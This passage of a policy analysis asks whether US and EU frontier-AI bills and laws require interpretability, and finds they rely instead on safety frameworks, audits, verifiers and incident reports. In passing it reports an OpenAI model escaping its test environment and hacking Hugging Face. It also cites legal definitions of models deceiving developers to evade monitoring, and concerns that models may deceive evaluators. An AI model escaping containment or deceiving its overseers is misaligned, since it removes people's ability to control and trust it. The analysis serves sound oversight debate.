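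Lofgren also opposed SB 1047 because, as she and Eshoo argued, California should leave the subject to Congress. She repeated this argument when the governor vetoed the bill, in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), so better science might not have won her support for a state law. Russell's position depends more on the claim, because he would allow a system onto the market if its developer could show that it was safe.

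Both Amodei and Lofgren also had interests at stake. Anthropic already published its safety policy and had a large interpretability team, so the disclosure law Amodei wanted would have been less of a burden for it than for some of its rivals. Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley. These interests don't make either of them insincere, and in 2023 Amodei had asked for tests that could have slowed his company.

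It is much harder to tell whether any of these arguments changed a decision. Governor Gavin Newsom called AI "a technology still in its infancy" in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). Lofgren had used almost the same words in August. So had a group of members of Congress who wrote to Newsom that month, according to the San Francisco Chronicle (2024). The similar wording is not enough to show that their letters persuaded him.

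But Newsom was arguing that regulation had to be adaptable, not that it should wait for better science. He objected that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in high-risk settings. Lofgren did not make that objection in her letter to Wiener. Amodei was asking for compulsory tests when he said in 2023 that the science was "in its infancy", so that phrase alone cannot show whose argument Newsom had accepted.

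## Bills and laws on frontier AI: what their clauses require

The laws on frontier AI in California, New York and the European Union do not require any developer to understand how its model works inside. A passage in a European code of practice about what evaluators should be able to look at comes closest. In Washington, one draft bill of 2026 mentioned interpretability twice, both times in clauses that assigned work to the government rather than to companies. The bill that replaced it does not use the word.

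Drafters have relied on behavioural tests, published safety plans, audits and incident reports. Interpretability could matter under several of these clauses, but only if a company or an auditor decides to use it.

### California and New York

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have been the strictest of the state laws. It would have required developers to test their models, take precautions and get outside audits, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

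One of its clauses required developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to it. This was about tracing harm to a particular model, which a company could do with good logs, though the wording sounds a little like interpretability.

A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law doesn't ban the release of dangerous models or require audits, and developers can meet its requirements without examining a model's activations.

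However, SB 53 does require companies to follow their own frameworks. If a company writes that it will study a model's internals before release, it has to do so, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it does not. A company that promises only behavioural tests does not have to study internals. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave experimental methods out of the framework, even if their company uses them.

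New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and made the act similar to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the states and abroad, on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks.

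### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation. Providers of the most powerful models, which the act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

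The required documentation includes a description of what the model is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". AI researchers often call a model's weights its parameters, so a literal reader could conclude that the provider has to explain what billions of weights do, which no provider could manage.

The phrase's history suggests a more modest meaning. The European Commission's 2021 proposal used almost the same words for the documentation of high-risk systems such as credit scoring, where "parameters" could easily mean inputs like income and age. Lawmakers seem to have carried the wording over when they added rules for general-purpose models. The words "as applicable" also let providers argue that the requirement doesn't apply to their model.

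The Code of Practice of July 2025, written by independent experts, sets out how providers can comply. It is voluntary, but most of the leading Western developers signed at least its safety chapter. Under that chapter, they evaluate models with behavioural methods such as question sets, simulated tasks, attempts to break the safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous.

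An appendix goes further, stating that the teams that evaluate a model should have adequate access to it, including, as appropriate, to its activations and other raw internal signals. Of all the texts here, this comes closest to giving interpretability work on frontier models a legal basis. It would help an evaluator who wants to run a probe but could otherwise only chat with the model. However, it doesn't require the evaluator to run one, and the developer has a say in what access is appropriate.

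The code also gives examples of safety measures a developer might use, including an emerging technique for "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning", the steps that many models write out before they answer. Reading these steps is easier than studying activations, but they may not match the computation that produced the answer.

### The federal bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in mid-2026. It covered topics ranging from workforce statistics to open-source software. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed it within hours.

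The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* mentions interpretability in two places. Section 102 would have had CAISI write voluntary guidelines on AI security, covering subjects including interpretability, supply chain threats and model tampering. Section 422 would have set up prize competitions for research on many subjects, including "AI interpretability and explainability", chip design, border security and updating the government's old computer code.

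Both clauses are operative because they direct officials to act. If enacted, they would have reached the third level of influence, because the government would have built interpretability into what it funds. The draft's duties for developers, in sections 111 and 112, covered safety frameworks, reports and audits, and the summary of those sections doesn't mention interpretability.

In July, Obernolte introduced a much shorter bill, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose 74 pages contain neither "interpretability" nor "explainability". The omission does not show that anyone objected to the subject, because the sponsors had cut the whole research title and Obernolte already had a separate bill to put CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the separate bill cleared a committee in June.

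The FRONTIER Act refers to what is inside a model only to prevent theft and copying. It defines "model weight" because developers have to protect their weights from theft. The phrase "internal representations" appears once, in a clause about emergency orders. If the Commerce Secretary suspends a model, the order also covers any later model that a developer trains largely on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations, so a company could not get around the order by copying the model.

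To control the risks themselves, the bill relies on several kinds of oversight:

- Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they did.
- Developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- The very largest also hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which judges whether their precautions are good enough and reports at least every six months.
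- The Commerce Secretary can suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill is still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's supporters, was trying to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He was responding to an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He could explain this problem to colleagues without mentioning how models work inside.

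By early December there were three serious bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. But as Hashim and colleagues describe it, Schiff's bill relies on independent verification organisations, like the FRONTIER Act.

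The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Models would have to meet the government's safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require it to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". That requirement could one day involve interpretability, because if AI systems do most of a company's research, a person who approves work they cannot follow is arguably not overseeing it meaningfully. But a regulator could also accept a rule that a named employee signs off on each training run.

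*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, transparency and emergency powers. Neither the announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions a duty to explain a model's mechanisms. This is only moderate evidence that the bills contain no such duty, since a short summary could easily leave out a minor clause. But a requirement that developers understand their models would be a major clause, and somebody would probably have noticed it.

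| Text | Status, December 2026 | Closest wording to interpretability | Relies mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 2024 | Actions "attributed" to the model | Safeguards, audits, ban on unreasonable risk |
| California SB 53 | In force | Incidents in which a model deceives its developer | Published frameworks, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | In effect from January 2027 | Close to SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports |
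| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | "Relevance of the different parameters", in documentation | Evaluation, adversarial testing, incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Evaluators' access to activations, as appropriate | Behavioural evaluation, safety frameworks |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, superseded | "Interpretability", in guidelines and research prizes | Frameworks, licensed verifiers |
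| FRONTIER Act, July text | In committee | "Internal representations", in a rule against copying | Frameworks, audits, licensed verifiers, emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | None in published accounts | Approval before release, independent verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | "Meaningful human oversight" | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards |

### How interpretability could matter without being named

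The FRONTIER Act's main test for the largest developers is whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as precautions good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $2 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $100 billion. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. The result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure well at present. If the danger is that the model might deceive its testers, evidence from the model's internals could change the estimate substantially.

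The bill leaves the choice of method to the verifiers. An organisation applying for a licence must submit a plan that lists the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use and explains how it will keep them up to date. It can lose the licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. If interpretability became clearly better than behavioural testing at detecting deception, a verifier that ignored it could therefore lose its licence. Developers must also give verifiers the information and systems that verifiers reasonably need, which could include access to activations.

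This would be a sensible way to bring interpretability into law gradually, but it depends on officials who can recognise when a method is obsolete and on verifiers willing to upset the companies that pay them.

The incident rules probably put developers that examine their models closely at a disadvantage. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a critical safety incident to include a model using deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Under the federal bill, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A company that runs good probes on its models will probably detect such incidents more often than one that runs none, so it will have more to report and more to explain to the public. A duty on all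 developers to examine their models would remove this disadvantage, but the FRONTIER Act does not contain one.

### Decisions by the executive branch

The Trump administration acted on frontier models several times in 2026, before Congress had passed anything. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says the administration's attitude changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. According to Bullock, officials had spent the preceding months dismissing national security worries about AI and mostly trying to override state laws.

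Executive Order 14409 provided for voluntary government review of frontier models before release. The White House finalised a framework for the tests in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. The public therefore can't tell whether the reviewers examine only a model's behaviour or also its internals. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Interpretability could provide such evidence, but a well-documented behavioural test would also be verifiable.

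In June the Commerce Department suspended two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the department used an export law to do this because the models' hacking abilities were so advanced. By that account, the government was concerned about what the models could do, which an evaluator can test without looking inside them.

Lieu's office was promoting a bill to require a kill switch for AI systems, and calling the use of an export law "awkward" suited its case for new legislation. Its description is therefore weaker evidence than the department's own order would be. Officials may also have doubted that Anthropic's safeguards would hold, and a better understanding of the models might have reassured them, but there is no sign that anyone made this argument. The FRONTIER Act would stop a future government from using export law in this way, because the Act's emergency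 orders would be the only legal way to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on September 29, is a set of voluntary commitments. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's task force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for "internal controls" would follow by the end of January. These are controls inside the company, such as rules on who may approve a release. An auditor could find that a developer fully meets these standards without learning anything about how its models work internally.

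None of these decisions is known to have rested on a claim that AI is opaque, although the same administration had made such a claim in its Action Plan a year earlier. It apparently restricted a model because of an ability the model had demonstrated.

### Why drafters leave it out

The most obvious reason is that there is no accepted way to measure how well someone understands a model. If a clause required developers to "adequately understand" their models, a court would have to decide what that meant. A researcher might be able to explain how a model names state capitals but know nothing about how it writes software, and there is no formula for calculating what percentage of the model that researcher understands.

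A reportable cyberattack is much easier to define, because an attack is at least an event with a date. Yet the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

Even with a way to measure interpretability, legislators would have to choose a pass mark. No current frontier model would meet a high one, so the law would amount to a ban, which people who want one could propose directly. If the mark were low enough for today's models to pass, developers could meet it with a few good case studies, and the public might read too much into the certificate.

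Behavioural testing has a similar problem. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports licensed verifiers but says that the tests they would need don't exist yet, that the most powerful models "remain mysterious", and that nobody can say when testing has been enough. It therefore argues for paying private organisations to invent better tests rather than writing today's tests into law.

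Drafters also want their laws to last. A bill written around sparse autoencoders in 2024 would have looked dated by March 2025, when Google DeepMind's team gave them lower priority. Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act is "built to adapt as the technology changes", and the FRONTIER Act lets verifiers update their methods without new legislation.

These are good reasons not to name a technique or set a score, but they are less convincing as reasons to leave out interpretability altogether, because legislators often use standards that nobody can measure. The FRONTIER Act bases its whole system of verification on "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which has no agreed measure. Its sponsors could have added that verifiers must consider evidence about a model's internals where reliable methods exist. More likely, they were thinking about outcomes, such as deaths and stolen weights, and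 saw interpretability as one of many possible ways to prevent them.

Leaving methods open also makes it very important who judges the evidence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) relays a November Associated Press report that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If officials can decide both which evidence counts and how much is enough, a company with White House connections may find the standard easier to meet. A good fixed test would give officials less discretion.

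### Proposals to require it

In an online essay from March 2023, *Towards Understanding-Based Safety Evaluations*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger suggested that developers should also have to show that they understand what their model is doing and why, using any method they liked. He feared that behavioural tests alone would fail if a model was trying to deceive its evaluators. He admitted that nobody knew how to test for such understanding, and this remains the main obstacle. He wrote the essay for AI safety researchers, and none of the bills and laws described here adopted the idea.

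A Senate bill came closer to having the government examine the models' internals. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The Department of Energy would have run a compulsory testing programme for the most advanced systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that did not comply. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) says that the programme would have examined a system's training data and weights.

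The department's scientists could not have learned how a system worked from its weights alone, but with them they could have tried interpretability methods on closed models, which most academics cannot do. The latest action recorded in LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) is the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025.

Amodei's proposal for a disclosure law has been the most successful, perhaps because its requirements were the lightest. SB 53 enacted most of it a few months after his 2025 essay, but left out the part about interpretability. A developer in California must publish how it assesses catastrophic risks, but does not have to say whether it has examined the model's internals. Adding that to the required disclosures would close the gap without setting a standard for interpretability, since a company that had not examined its model's internals could say so.
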